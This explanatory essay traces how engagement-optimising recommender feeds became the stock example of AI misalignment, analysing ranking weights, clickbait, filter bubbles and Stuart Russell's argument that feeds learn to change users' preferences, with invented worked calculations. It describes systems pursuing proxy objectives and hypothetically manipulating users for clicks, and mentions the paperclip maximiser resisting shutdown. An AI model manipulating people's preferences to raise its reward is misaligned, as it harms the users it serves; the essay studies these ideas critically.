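# How recommender systems became the stock example in arguments about AI risk

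## What is the recommender example?

Writers on the risks of artificial intelligence use the recommender example to show that a machine can do exactly what its builders asked and still cause harm that none of them wanted. In its usual form, a social media company builds software that chooses what each person sees, and sets it to get as many clicks as possible. The software succeeds, but it also makes users angrier and more extreme, which nobody at the company planned. Writers then argue that if a fairly simple program with a slightly wrong goal can do so much harm, a far more capable one could do much worse. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, gave the example its best-known form, in which the software also learns to change people so that their clicks become easier to predict.

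The software in the story is a recommender system, which picks and orders the items a person sees, such as the posts in a news feed or the suggested videos beside the one now playing. Engagement means measured user activity, such as clicks, likes, comments, shares and viewing time. The click-through rate is the share of displayed items that the user clicks on. How much the example proves depends on what these systems compute.

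### How a feed ranks posts

A company that runs a feed may care about advertising revenue, or about whether people will still be using the app next year. Arvind Narayanan (2023), in *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, points out that nobody has a good way to measure how showing someone a single post affects such distant goals, so they are little help in choosing the next post. Platforms can count the clicks and comments on every post, so almost every large platform ranks posts mainly by how likely the user is to engage with them.

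The work runs in stages. A quick filter cuts the pool of available posts down to a few hundred candidates. For each candidate, a statistical model then estimates the probability that this particular user will take each of several actions. The model has learned from records of past behaviour, and in effect it answers one question: how did people like this user respond to posts like this one? Next the software multiplies each probability by a weight, a number that expresses how much the company wants that action to count, and adds up the results:

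$$\text{score} = w_{\text{click}}P(\text{click}) + w_{\text{comment}}P(\text{comment}) + w_{\text{share}}P(\text{share})$$

The post with the highest score goes to the top. Smaller corrections follow, for instance to stop one prolific author from filling the screen.

In this example, a feed has three posts to place, and the company weights a click at 1, a comment at 5 and a share at 30. The numbers are invented, and the probabilities are much higher than real ones. Narayanan puts the chance that a user engages with a recommended post below 1 per cent on most platforms.

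| Post | P(click) | P(comment) | P(share) | Score with share weight 30 | Score with share weight 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friend's holiday photograph | 0.30 | 0.08 | 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.715 |
| Celebrity headline | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 1.20 | 0.630 |
| Furious political post | 0.20 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 2.00 | 0.575 |

The photograph's first score, for example, is 0.30 × 1 + 0.08 × 5 + 0.01 × 30 = 1.00. The political post scores highest, at 2.00, and three quarters of that comes from the chance of a share. Cutting the weight on a share from 30 to 1.5 reverses the order, even though the users, the model's predictions and the other weights stay the same. The photograph rises to first place, the celebrity headline stays second, and the political post drops to last.

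In 2018 Facebook began ranking posts by a score it called "meaningful social interactions", which it hoped would favour posts from friends and family over those from media and brands. According to Narayanan, a reshare counted 30 times as much as a like. The following year the company realised that viral posts were much more likely to contain misinformation, and in 2020 it cut the reshare weight to 1.5. Comments kept a high weight, and Narayanan suspects that this continued to favour divisive posts, because arguments reliably draw comments.

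X, formerly Twitter, has published much of its own recommender system. Its description of the For You feed lists fifteen actions that the model predicts, and some of them, such as blocking or reporting an author, carry negative weights. In the figures that X released in August 2026, copying a post's link counts for about 20, a reply for 5, a repost for 1 and a like for 0.5, according to Hutchinson (2026), in *X algorithm insights highlight key posting strategies*. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, an unsigned guide to the code, explains that each weight multiplies the predicted probability that one viewer will act, so the figures do not mean that one copied link is worth forty likes. A rare action needs a large weight to affect the total at all.

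The weights also change. In 2023 a reply weighed 27 times as much as a retweet, according to NYU Center for Social Media and Politics' *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm*. In August 2026 it weighed five times as much. Twitter stored the weights separately from the rest of its code because they needed such frequent adjustment, as Narayanan noted in a later essay, *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* (2023). So the "goal" in the recommender example is, in practice, a short list of numbers that employees choose and can edit. The system multiplies these numbers by predictions from machine learning.

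### When a proxy fails

In this example, engagement is a proxy objective, a measurable quantity that engineers build a system to maximise in place of what they or the users value. Proxies fail in ordinary ways, and clickbait is the simplest case.

For years YouTube suggested videos based on how many clicks they received. YouTube's *Changes to Related and Recommended Videos* (2012) compared this to suggesting a television show because many people had briefly flipped to it. Uploaders worked out what drew clicks, and YouTube conceded in another post that year that thumbnails showing cleavage did so whether or not anyone went on to watch the video. The company switched to favouring videos that people kept watching.

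Facebook had the same problem with headlines. El-Arini and Tang (2014), in *News Feed FYI*, defined click-baiting as posting a link whose headline urges people to click without telling them much about what they will see. Such posts got a lot of clicks, which moved them higher in the feed, where more people saw them. Yet when Facebook surveyed its users, 80 per cent of the time they preferred headlines that helped them decide before clicking whether to read the article. Facebook therefore began to take account of whether people stayed away reading after a click or came straight back, and of how many of those who clicked also liked or discussed the post.

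Two years later, Blank and Xu (2016) announced in *More Articles You Want to Spend Time Viewing* that the feed would also predict how long each user would spend on an article, within a threshold so that long articles did not gain just for being long. The feed still used clicks, and reading time corrected for some of what clicks didn't measure.

The company had its own reasons to fix this, since people who keep feeling cheated may stop coming back. But time spent is also a proxy, because someone can watch an angry video to the end and regret it afterwards. TikTok treats finishing a video as a strong sign of interest, and clips under 15 seconds continue to dominate there. Narayanan thinks this may be because people are more likely to finish them.

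Writers on AI call this kind of gap misalignment, meaning that a system pursues goals other than the ones people intended for it. Whether a system is misaligned therefore depends on whose intentions are meant. Clickbait ran against the users' intentions and, before long, the company's as well. In another episode from Narayanan's essay, Facebook trained models in early 2021 to recognise posts that users had called "bad for the world" in surveys, so that it could move them down the feed. The first successful model suppressed objectionable content, but people then opened the app less often, and Facebook put a weaker version into service. The resulting feed was misaligned with what users said was good for society. It is much harder to say that it was misaligned with the company, which knew about the trade-off when it chose the weaker version.

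### Paperclips and planning

Before recommender feeds became the stock example among writers on AI risk, they used the paperclip maximiser. The philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined an AI of superhuman ability whose only instruction is to make paperclips. The AI has no malice, but human bodies contain matter that could become paperclips, and humans might switch it off, so it turns the whole world, including its makers, into paperclips. The story shows how a harmless-sounding goal could become lethal in a system with enough power and no other aim to restrain it. But it sounds absurd and the machine does not exist, whereas most people who hear the recommender example have used a feed.

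A paperclip maximiser plans ahead, whereas the ranking formula above only scores the posts now available by what the user is likely to do with them. Choosing what gives the best result at the next step is short-horizon optimisation, and choosing what gives the best result over many steps is long-horizon optimisation. The two can lead to opposite choices. Facebook found, according to Narayanan, that showing people more notifications raised engagement in the short term but lowered it over a year, so a week-long test would have led the company to choose the wrong policy.

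One way to build a system with a long horizon is reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial which actions bring the most reward over time. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the reward is one point per click and that a certain user will always click on half of the cooking videos the feed offers. The same user has a 40 per cent chance of clicking on the first conspiracy video offered, and a 70 per cent chance of clicking on each one after that. A short-horizon system offers cooking, because 0.5 is more than 0.4. Over ten videos, though, cooking brings an expected 5 clicks, and conspiracy brings 0.4 + 9 × 0.7 = 6.7. A system that learns from the ten-video total will tend to settle on conspiracy. It doesn't need to represent persuasion or belief to do this, because changing the user brings more clicks. The ranking formula alone does not show whether any real feed has learned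 in this way.

### Three claims in one story

The recommender example combines three claims, and people who argue about it often have different claims in mind. The *proxy claim* is that feeds maximise engagement, which differs from what users value. The *preference-change claim* is that feeds learn to change users' preferences so that users click more. The *harm claim* is that feeds have damaged people or politics on a large scale by pursuing engagement.

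Any one of these claims could be true while the other two are false, so evidence for one is not evidence for the others. Told quickly, they sound like steps in a single process, in which the wrong goal leads the feed to change people and the change does the damage. The clickbait episode supports the proxy claim, at least for the feeds of that time, but has no bearing on whether feeds change people.

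Before YouTube switched to viewing time, it ranked videos by clicks, which pushed up videos with misleading thumbnails that viewers then abandoned. If those thumbnails did nothing worse than waste people's time, the proxy claim holds even though nobody's tastes changed and the annoyance was too mild to count as large-scale damage. The proxy claim also has the most direct support, because the companies have described their formulas and admitted some of the failures. 404 Media's *X's algorithm feeds off ragebait and impacts Democrats more, study finds* (2026) covers a study that likewise found that X's feed put engagement first. "Maximise" is still slightly too strong, because the systems also correct for variety and give negative weight to posts that a user would probably block or report.

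The preference-change claim can be true even if the proxy and harm claims are false. Suppose a feed's users click only on things that they would, on reflection, be glad to have seen. Engagement and value then coincide, so the proxy claim is false. Suppose also that the system trains over a long horizon and that people who follow chess click more than people who follow nothing in particular. The feed gradually turns casual users into chess enthusiasts because this makes them click more, and they are content with the result. Changing their preferences without consent is open to serious objection, but that objection is separate from the harm claim.

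The harm claim can also be true on its own. Narayanan remarks that people who consume election misinformation may love it. Suppose they do, and would say the same after a year's thought, so the feed gives them what they value. (Anyone who doubts that people can value being misled can substitute posts that are true but inflammatory.) Suppose also that the feed ranks posts only for the next click and doesn't change its users' tastes. If enough of these users act on what they read, an election can still go badly, including for people who have never opened the app. A more accurate measure of what users value would not prevent this, because the feed already gives them what they value.

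## How did critics of social media come to call feeds a runaway AI?

Eli Pariser, a left-leaning American activist who had run the campaigning group MoveOn, wanted to hear from his conservative friends but noticed that their posts had vanished from his Facebook feed. The software had dropped them because he clicked more often on links from liberal friends. In *The Filter Bubble* (2011) he argued that the same thing was happening across the web. Google had started to personalise search results for all its users in December 2009. When two of Pariser's friends searched for "BP" during the 2010 oil spill, one got investment news and the other got news of the spill. The book's title became the usual name for the narrow range of information that personalised selection shows a person.

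The ranking formula alone can produce the effect Pariser described. If a user clicks on 60 per cent of the liberal posts she sees and 40 per cent of the conservative ones, a ten-place feed ranked purely by the chance of a click will show her only liberal posts. Her feed becomes completely one-sided even though her preference is mild and hasn't changed. The software also stops learning about her interest in conservative posts, since she can't click on posts she never sees. Pariser worried that people's interests would narrow in turn, but his main complaint was about hidden editing, because people had not chosen the filter and could not see what it left out.

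After Donald Trump won the US presidential election in 2016, many commentators blamed Facebook for spreading misinformation and dividing Americans. Tim O'Reilly, a publisher of programming manuals, wrote in his book *WTF? What's the Future and Why It's Up to Us* (2017) that the election had shown how strong the filter bubble was. He pointed to a Wall Street Journal site that showed stories for very liberal and very conservative Facebook users side by side, and found the difference shocking.

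### Persuasion by design

Tristan Harris blamed the people who design apps. He graduated in computer science from Stanford in 2006, after taking a class at the university's Persuasive Technology Lab. B.J. Fogg, the behaviour scientist who ran the lab, taught students how software can get people to do things. Fogg later reduced his approach to the rule that people act when they are motivated enough, the action is easy enough and something prompts them at that moment. A phone notification is one such prompt, and a single tap makes the action easy. Harris's project partner, Mike Krieger, later co-founded Instagram. In *Making Technology Less Manipulative*, a talk at Stanford, Harris (2017) recalled that students in the last class of the term discussed what would happen if someone had a complete profile of how one person's mind works and could use it to persuade that person of anything.

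At his own start-up, Apture, Harris encountered a clear case of a proxy objective that didn't involve AI. Apture made a tool that let readers highlight something on a web page and learn more about it, and he recruited staff by promising to help the world learn. But customers such as *The Economist* wanted readers to spend more time on their sites, so the company had to deliver that. Harris says he couldn't admit the gap between the two goals, even to himself, until he and some fellow founders started a confidential group called Doubt Club.

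After Google bought Apture, Harris joined the Gmail team. His colleagues discussed whether the app should bounce when people scrolled, and he felt that nobody was asking whether email did its users any good. In 2013 he argued in a slide deck that fifty designers at three Californian companies were influencing what two billion people would think and do. He sent it to about ten colleagues and half expected to lose his job. The next morning 150 people had the deck open at once, and later that day 450 did. Larry Page, Google's chief executive, heard about it in three meetings. An executive then gave Harris a place in a New York lab, where he studied the ethics of persuasion for three years under a title he chose, design ethicist.

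After Google, Harris campaigned through Time Well Spent, a non-profit movement he had co-founded, which led to the Center for Humane Technology. His favourite example was the Snapchat streak, a count of how many days in a row two friends have exchanged messages. Snapchat wants people to open the app every day, and teenagers who start out wanting to talk to a friend end up wanting to keep the streak going. Harris noted that a meditation app can use the same feature without raising the same objection, because people who count their days of meditation presumably want to meditate. He therefore judged persuasion by whether the persuader and the user have the same goal.

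Streaks are probably the clearest case in Harris's work of a product that gives people a new desire. But Snapchat's designers came up with the feature, and it works the same way for everyone until they change it. Those designers may deserve blame for persuading teenagers, but it is hard to describe them as a runaway AI. To make that argument, Harris needed software that selects something different for each user.

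### Genies and broomsticks

Other people had connected feeds with fears about AI before Harris spoke at Stanford. In April 2017 *Vanity Fair* published an interview in which Elon Musk imagined an AI built to pick strawberries that keeps improving until it decides human beings are in the way of the strawberry fields. HotAir's *How humans will lose control of artificial intelligence* (2017), an excerpt from an article that appeared around the same time, considered the dangers of existing systems. Finale Doshi-Velez, a computer scientist at Harvard, said in the article that she was more concerned with unnoticed flaws in those systems, since one mistake could affect millions of people. The article also discussed fake news, arguing that once the web became a place to make money, people built algorithms to make as much as possible, and truth lost out to whatever readers would share.

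O'Reilly's comparison was more exact. He finished his book in February 2017 and it came out on 10 October, according to Soonish, a podcast that interviewed him. In it, he calls the false stories of the 2016 campaign the work of "digital djinns given poorly framed instructions". A djinn in the Arabian tales grants a wish exactly as its owner words it, so a careless wish ends badly. In his talks, O'Reilly also used the example of Mickey Mouse in *Fantasia*, who enchants a broom to fetch water and cannot make it stop.

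The technical term for the wish is an objective function, the quantity that a program is built to make as large as possible. In *What'd I miss?*, his review of the year, O'Reilly recalled Bostrom's paperclips and Musk's strawberries, then said that Facebook's feed was already an example of a runaway objective function, so nobody needed to look to the far future for one. Facebook had programmed the feed to show people more of what they liked, commented on and shared, expecting this to bring friends closer together. It also helped hyperpartisan stories spread and gave spammers and Russian agents an opening. The Russians planted stories through fake accounts, and when people shared them, the software showed people more of the same, without the Russians having to alter the algorithm.

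O'Reilly's argument joins the proxy claim to the harm claim. He thought that feeds reinforce people's beliefs, but his argument doesn't depend on software that learns to change anyone. A feed that obeyed a bad instruction would have given the Russians the same opening even if its users' tastes were fixed. He feared AI because it would *not* have a mind of its own and would keep carrying out wishes whose consequences people had not understood.

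O'Reilly considered financial markets the chief culprit, and in the chapter on rogue AI he corrects readers who think he is describing Google or Facebook. He thought markets had come to raise returns for shareholders at the expense of everything else, and that the feed was a smaller and more familiar case of the same mistake.

### "Basically already happened"

Harris gave his Stanford talk on 1 November 2017, three weeks after O'Reilly's book appeared. In the transcript, he tells the audience the date and says that Congress is questioning Facebook, Google and Twitter about the election. Russell's book *Human Compatible* came out two years later.

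The argument starts with companies that depend on advertising and so compete for people's time. When one finds a better way to hold attention, others copy it. Twitter showed each user's follower count, Instagram did the same, and people came back every day to see whether their number had grown. Harris said the companies added AI as the competition got harder. YouTube could then predict which of millions of videos would keep a particular person watching, and Facebook could do the same with news stories.

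Harris then asked the audience to think about chess. A chess program begins with odd-looking moves, gets better, and eventually beats the world champion, Garry Kasparov. After that it stays ahead of every human. The same thing happened with Go, when Google's AlphaGo beat the best players. He said that companies had now pointed this kind of machine at the user's mind, that it was playing twenty steps ahead, and that every click strengthened it, because attention brought in money, which bought more computing power.

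Harris then described the paperclip maximiser and the researchers trying to prevent one, and said that "the amazing thing is that this basically already happened". In his account, companies had built a runaway AI that steered the thoughts of two billion people, and the public hadn't noticed because the companies called it a news feed, or recommended videos.

The argument relies heavily on the comparison with chess, which is weaker than it sounds. Engineers and grandmasters tuned Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Kasparov in 1997, by hand, and it won by searching through enormous numbers of possible continuations. It did not work its way up from odd-looking moves. It could search ahead because the rules of chess determine which positions can follow each move, but no such rules determine what a person will do after seeing a post. AlphaGo did learn by playing, but it played millions of games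 against itself, whereas a feed depends on clicks from real people, which come more slowly. The ranking formula doesn't look twenty steps ahead, and Harris gave no evidence in the talk that any feed did.

During audience questions, Harris added what he considered the deepest danger. He thought the best way to hold a person's attention is to show them a version of reality that confirms what they already believe, and that if a feed does this to everybody, society no longer has any shared facts. This is Pariser's filter bubble, and it is hard to square with the chess game, in which a winning feed could move people to any view, because a feed that confirms people's views may leave those views roughly unchanged. The two ideas would be compatible if repeated confirmation pushed people towards more extreme views, but that needs separate evidence.

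Harris also addressed the standard question of why people couldn't simply turn off a dangerous AI. Bostrom's AI has a reason to prevent this, but Facebook's feed would do nothing to stop an engineer from shutting it down. Harris accepted that people could physically turn the feed off, but said the consequences for the company made this impossible in practice. He then described corporations as robots that have no choice but to maximise profit. On this account, the business is what has run away, and the software is one of its tools.

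His remedies therefore focused on how companies make money. He thought asking Facebook or Snapchat to capture less attention was useless, since their income depended on capturing it. Apple and Samsung make their money from devices, so he wanted them to redesign phones to protect people from the apps. He also recommended products that people pay for directly, because the companies that make them have less reason to waste users' time.

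### The company as the machine

Before the end of 2017, two science fiction writers compared technology companies themselves to a runaway AI. Ted Chiang's *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear*, which BuzzFeed published on 18 December, began with Musk's strawberry-picker. Chiang thought that a machine that pursues one goal without evaluating whether it should resembled a technology company. He argued that billionaires who had built such companies assumed a superintelligent AI would behave as they did. In his view, they had imagined unchecked capitalism destroying the world and mistaken this for a prediction about computers.

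Charles Stross developed the idea further in *Dude you broke the Future*, a talk to a congress of hackers in Leipzig later that month. He called corporations "very old, very slow" AIs. A corporation is a legal person with goals, and it can replace any of its employees and keep pursuing those goals. Each has an overt goal, such as making cars or beer, and an underlying goal of bringing in revenue, which it needs to survive. It usually earns revenue by pursuing the overt goal, but sometimes it is easier to change its surroundings, for instance by lobbying for laws that favour its product.

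Stross then applied this to feeds. He traced the trouble to around 1995, when companies began to pay for the web through advertising. Advertisers compete for attention, which is scarce because a week has only 168 hours, and most adverts bore most people. The industry therefore has to learn what interests each person, and Stross called it a paperclip maximiser that needed a theory of the human mind to succeed. Facebook and Twitter adjust what they show to attract attention, and people look at threats and horrors as readily as at pleasant things. If a user reacts more strongly to a public hanging than to a couple kissing, the software will show the hanging.

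Boing Boing (2017) admired Stross's talk but rejected the idea that the web might have turned out better if it had charged readers small sums instead of relying on advertising. A company that earned a fraction of a cent per page view would still want people to open as many pages as possible, so it would have had the same reason to provoke them. Boing Boing instead blamed the financial deregulation of preceding decades, which had led companies to put growth above everything else. The objection to charging by the page also counts against Harris's hope that companies would behave better if people paid for their products, at least where people pay that way. A flat monthly fee gives the company less reason to drive up use, although it still has to persuade people not to cancel.

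Stross saw limits to the comparison. The paperclip maximiser has one goal, but companies have several, including whatever their current bosses want, and governments can regulate them. Cars became much safer after laws required seat belts and crumple zones. He was pessimistic about doing the same for software, because industries often capture their regulators and laws change slowly. But in his car example, people corrected a maximiser after it had done a lot of damage, which nobody in Bostrom's story gets the chance to do.

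Chiang and Stross both used the comparison between companies and AI to argue against fears of superintelligence. Stross called the idea of a technological singularity, in which AI improves itself beyond human control, a warmed-over Christian heresy. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who wrote the blog Slate Star Codex, replied to Chiang in January 2018 that the conclusion didn't follow. His post, *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers*, accepts that companies and a future AI would be similar, since both would push relentlessly towards one goal. Alexander's example was Facebook. The people who work there know perfectly well that offline friendships matter, but the company has no incentive to act on that knowledge. He thought a superintelligent AI might likewise understand human values and be indifferent to them. But he argued that the resemblance doesn't show such an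 AI will never exist, just as the resemblance between fusion power plants and stars doesn't show that engineers will never build a fusion plant.

One reader replied in the comments that Chiang's subject was capitalism and that he had never offered the comparison as evidence that AI was safe. That seems a fair reading of part of the essay, but Chiang also suggested that the warnings came from the psychology of the people giving them. Alexander's point about analogies holds either way, and it applies equally to anyone arguing in the opposite direction. A harmful feed proves that a simple optimiser can do harm, but not that anyone will build a far more powerful one.

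### YouTube and the extremes

Early in 2018 critics turned from Facebook to YouTube and made more specific claims about the software. Guillaume Chaslot, a French engineer, had worked on YouTube's recommendations until 2013, the year after the switch from clicks to viewing time. In a February 2018 article in *The Guardian*, he said that viewing time had become the company's priority and that the software favoured sensational and divisive videos because they kept people watching.

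He had written a program to look for the effect from outside YouTube. It searched the site for a term, such as a candidate's name, opened a video from the results, followed the recommendations through several rounds, and recorded which videos came up most often. During the 2016 campaign, it found far more recommended videos that favoured Trump than favoured Hillary Clinton, whichever candidate's name it searched for. YouTube disputed the method and said that its recommendations reflected what people searched for and watched. The program had no viewing history, so it recorded YouTube's general recommendations, not the ones shown to regular viewers. It also could not measure whether anyone who watched the videos came to believe them.

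Zeynep Tufekci, a sociologist then at the University of North Carolina, gave the charge its most quoted form the next month in a *New York Times* article titled *YouTube, the Great Radicalizer*. After she watched Trump rallies on YouTube for her research, the site began to suggest white supremacist videos and Holocaust denial. She opened another account to watch videos of Clinton and Bernie Sanders, and it soon offered her left-wing conspiracy theories. Outside politics, videos about vegetarianism led to videos about veganism, and videos about jogging led to videos about ultramarathons. Tufekci suggested that the software had detected that people like videos that go a little further than the last one they watched. She compared it to a restaurant that keeps serving people more sugar and fat because they keep eating it.

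Tufekci's evidence was mostly her own viewing, supported by Chaslot's work, and researchers only later tested the pattern on large numbers of users. But the mechanism she described differs from Pariser's. He argued that software keeps people within their existing interests by giving them more of the same, whereas she argued that it leads viewers to material they would not have gone to directly.

A feed could produce this drift without planning it. Suppose videos come in five levels of intensity, and a viewer used to one level has a 50 per cent chance of clicking on another video at that level, a 60 per cent chance at one level up and a 20 per cent chance at two levels up. Software that always picks the video most likely to be clicked next will offer one level up each time. If each video gets viewers used to its level, someone who starts at level one reaches level five after four videos, though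 they would probably have turned down level five at the start. So even if Tufekci was right about where viewers ended up, it would not follow that YouTube had learned to change them to get more clicks, since the change could be a by-product of maximizing the chance of each next click.

In a September 2017 tweet that O'Reilly quotes, Tufekci herself complains that too many people worry about what AI will do to us, as if it were an independent being, and too few about what power will do with AI.

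### Facebook as a control loop

François Chollet, the Google engineer who wrote Keras, a popular machine-learning library, had a similar worry about power. On 21 March 2018, during the scandal over Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had obtained the data of 50 million Facebook users, he posted a long Twitter thread about what he considered the larger problem. Morlock Elloi (2018), in *Please show some conscience*, reposted it in full to a mailing list. Chollet argued that Facebook can measure almost everything about its users and also decides what information they see. A system that can observe something and act on it can try to control it. It can show people certain posts, observe how their opinions and behaviour change, and adjust the posts until it observes the desired result. He called this a reinforcement-learning loop for human behaviour.

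Chollet's argument is much closer to a mechanism than Harris's chess game. Reinforcement learning needs information about the current situation, a set of available actions and a reward, and Chollet could point to the first two in any feed. The situation is what the company knows about the user, and the actions are the posts it could show. He also thought the human mind was an easy target because it has fixed weaknesses, such as a need for social approval, that nobody can repair the way programmers fix a security hole.

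Chollet's argument differs from the usual recommender example in the reward. In his loop, somebody chooses the opinions the system should produce, so a system that produces them has done what its owner intended. That would be a frightening use of power, but the system would be misaligned only with its users and with society. In the recommender example, the company wants only clicks, and changed opinions are an accident. The same loop could serve either purpose, depending on the reward. Chollet's thread therefore helps to explain how a feed could change people, but it does not support the idea that one has run out of control.

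He did not think that it had happened yet, either. He asked why the world hadn't ended if mass control of opinion was already possible in theory, and answered that "we're really bad at AI". By his account, the whole industry targeted its adverts with logistic regression, a simple statistical method, until 2015, and more powerful learning systems began to reach news feeds only around 2016. For present-day evidence he relied on Facebook's experiments, which he said had successfully controlled users' moods. The best known of them, which Facebook's researchers published in 2014, altered the feeds of nearly 700,000 people for a week. It caused a scandal because nobody had asked the users' permission, but it changed the share of positive or negative words in their posts by at most about a tenth of a percentage point.

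Chollet was also a sceptic about superintelligence. His essay *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*, published a few months earlier, rejects the idea that each AI could design a better one until the result was far beyond human understanding. Mind Matters (2018) quotes one of his arguments: billions of human brains have come and gone, and none of them, working alone, has designed an intelligence greater than itself. So when he said that controlling a population did not require superintelligent AI, he was offering the feed as a danger to take seriously instead. Harris, by contrast, drew on the fear of runaway AI to make feeds alarming.

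Nautilus' *Is Facebook Really Scarier Than Google?* (2018) reports that people shared the thread thousands of times, and that the journalist Glenn Greenwald praised it but reminded readers that Google also used AI with little public oversight. Chollet replied that essentially nothing about the threat applied to Google, because only Facebook combined an opaque feed with experiments on its users and what he called morally bankrupt leadership. But Google owns YouTube, which has the data about users and the control over what they see that the loop Chollet described needs. Tufekci's article about YouTube had appeared eleven days before.

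The technology site The Verge made the same point about YouTube, but its main objection was that people are hard to persuade. Its article *If Facebook controls your mind, so do a lot of other tech companies* quotes the political scientist Brendan Nyhan, who cites an estimate that showing people one more political advert shifts the votes of about two in every 10,000. People also had many sources of news besides Facebook. Economists had found that political polarisation in the United States had grown fastest among the elderly, who use the internet least. The Verge accepted that people often believe false stories, but thought loyalties tied to identity were much harder to change. A feed could reinforce conservatives' existing beliefs more easily than it could turn them into liberals.

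These are good reasons to doubt that Facebook was "in control" of anyone's politics in 2018, as Chollet had put it, but they are weaker evidence against his prediction. The estimate of two votes in 10,000 is for a single advert, whereas Chollet was describing software that chooses much of what a person reads over many years and adjusts to each response. Small effects might add up over that time, or they might fade or cancel out, and the figure for one advert doesn't show which. Votes are also unusually hard to change. People hold on to a party for decades, but they pick up and drop interests in diets, hobbies and celebrities all the time, and a feed rewarded only for clicks could gain from changing those interests without changing any votes.

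## What does Stuart Russell's click-through argument say?

Stuart Russell's version of the argument requires only a company that wants clicks, while Chollet's loop requires someone who wants to change users' opinions. Russell made the argument in a single paragraph of *Human Compatible*, a book for general readers published in October 2019, two years after Harris's talk at Stanford.

Russell and Peter Norvig wrote the most widely used textbook on AI. Its first three editions taught what Russell now calls the standard model, in which people fix an objective and the machine finds the actions that best achieve it. He accepts some responsibility for this in the Future of Life Institute podcast *Steven Pinker and Stuart Russell on the Foundations* (2020). *Human Compatible* argues that the standard model is a mistake, because people can't write down everything they care about and a powerful machine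 will sacrifice whatever they leave out. Russell uses the feed as an example of a machine that is already doing this.

### The argument in six steps

The paragraph runs together claims of quite different kinds, so it helps to number them.

1. Companies typically design feeds to maximise click-through. This is a claim about deployed systems.
2. If a user is more predictable, the feed can supply items that the user will probably click on, which brings in more money. This is mostly logic, although the word "predictable" turns out to cause trouble.
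3. People with more extreme political views tend to be more predictable in what they click on. This is a claim about people.
4. The algorithm therefore learns to change users' preferences so that they become more predictable. Logic says only that a system able to look far enough ahead would do this if it paid. Whether real feeds look that far ahead is a fact about the systems, and whether posts change people enough to make it pay is a fact about people.
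5. The consequences include the resurgence of fascism, the breakdown of the social contract that supports democracies, and potentially the end of the European Union and NATO. These are claims about politics and its causes.
6. A really intelligent algorithm could do much more. This is an extrapolation, which Russell puts as an invitation to imagine it.

The argument's first step was already out of date in 2019. YouTube had stopped ranking videos by clicks in 2012, and Facebook had been using a weighted score of several actions since 2018. This weakens the argument only slightly, since a system could also get more comments or viewing time by changing people.

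Russell supports the third step only with a joking aside in brackets, where he says it's hard to imagine what sort of article a die-hard centrist would reliably click on. But politics isn't the only thing that makes people predictable. Someone devoted to one football club will click on nearly anything about it. If a feed were turning people into more profitable users, it might draw them to football or knitting as readily as to fascism, so the argument needs a further reason to expect political extremes.

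The fourth step has the largest gap. Russell writes that the algorithm learns to alter the user's mind "like any rational entity", and in AI a rational agent picks the actions it can expect to achieve its objective. But he doesn't think real machines are rational in that sense. In Preposterous Universe's *Stuart Russell on Making Artificial Intelligence Compatible with Humans*, a 2020 podcast with the physicist Sean Carroll, he explained that in many situations a program would have to run until the universe ended to find the best action. A feed could change users without being perfectly rational, but the fact that changing them would serve its objective doesn't show that any feed has learned how to do it.

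On the fifth step, Russell allows that the software had "a helping hand from some humans", but he doesn't say how much they helped. Readers can't tell from his paragraph how much of the blame for the politics of the 2010s belongs to feeds and how much to other causes.

### When does it pay to change a user?

The logical core of the argument is sound, and a small calculation shows when it applies. Suppose a feed can show someone posts of type A or type B. The user clicks on A 12 per cent of the time, and seeing it leaves them as they were. They click on B only 8 per cent of the time, but each showing has a 5 per cent chance of turning them into a person who clicks on B 30 per cent of the time from then on. (All the numbers are invented.)

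For a single showing, A is better. If the feed keeps showing B, though, the chance that the user is still unchanged shrinks by a twentieth each time, so the expected number of clicks from showing number *t* is

$$0.08 \times 0.95^{\,t-1} + 0.30 \times \left(1 - 0.95^{\,t-1}\right)$$

By the fifth showing this is slightly above 0.12, so each further showing of B is worth more than a showing of A. B doesn't make up its early losses until the tenth showing.

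| Showings so far | Total expected clicks from A | Total expected clicks from B | Chance that B has changed the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.12 | 0.08 | 5% |
| 5 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 23% |
| 9 | 1.08 | 1.07 | 37% |
| 10 | 1.20 | 1.23 | 40% |
| 20 | 2.40 | 3.18 | 64% |
| 50 | 6.00 | 10.94 | 92% |

A system that picks whatever is most likely to get the next click will keep choosing A as long as the user doesn't change. A system that learns from total clicks over fifty showings will favour B, and by the end it will have changed about nine users in ten.

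The result depends heavily on how easily people change. If each showing of B has a 0.1 per cent chance of changing the user instead of 5 per cent, fifty showings produce about 4.3 clicks, against 6.0 from A, and B doesn't catch up until the user has seen it more than 400 times. A forum user made roughly this objection to Russell in zdgroff (2021), *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing users' preferences?* According to the post, a sufficiently sophisticated system would change people, but present ones probably don't. Making a person more predictable is hard, so the gain from trying would probably be tiny compared with the gain from showing people what they already like, and it would get lost in random variation.

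The point about size is stronger than the point about noise. A platform with billions of users can average out much of the noise, but if the trade is a bad one, more data won't make it profitable.

The same post also points out that people's behaviour can change without their tastes changing. Suppose YouTube recommends a channel that someone had never heard of, and they then watch a lot of its videos. The recommendation has produced more clicks and changed the person's behaviour, but their tastes may be the same, and they may only have learned that the channel exists. In the calculation above, the jump from 8 to 30 per cent could come from a conversion to a new ideology or the discovery of a good comedian, and the record of clicks would look the same. Russell's claim is about what people want, so it needs evidence that can distinguish a change in tastes from the discovery of something that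 suits existing ones.

### Predictable people and profitable people

A user who never clicks is perfectly predictable but worth nothing to the company. If a feed were designed to maximize predictability, it could succeed by boring everyone until they stopped clicking.

A prediction that an unchanged user will ignore a post of type A is right 88 per cent of the time. The same prediction for a changed user shown a post of type B is right only 70 per cent of the time. The feed has made this user harder to predict while raising the click rate two and a half times, from 12 to 30 per cent.

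Russell's wording still has a sensible idea behind it. Imagine two people who would each click on one in ten of all the posts on a site. The first person's clicks follow no pattern that the software can find, so any post it shows them has a 10 per cent chance of a click. The second person clicks on every post about a certain football club and on nothing else, so the software can fill their feed with the club and get a click every time. Both would click on the same number of posts, so the tenfold difference comes entirely from being able to predict which ones. Predictability is therefore valuable when there is already plenty that the user would click on, because the feed gains from a high chance of a click on the best item it can find.

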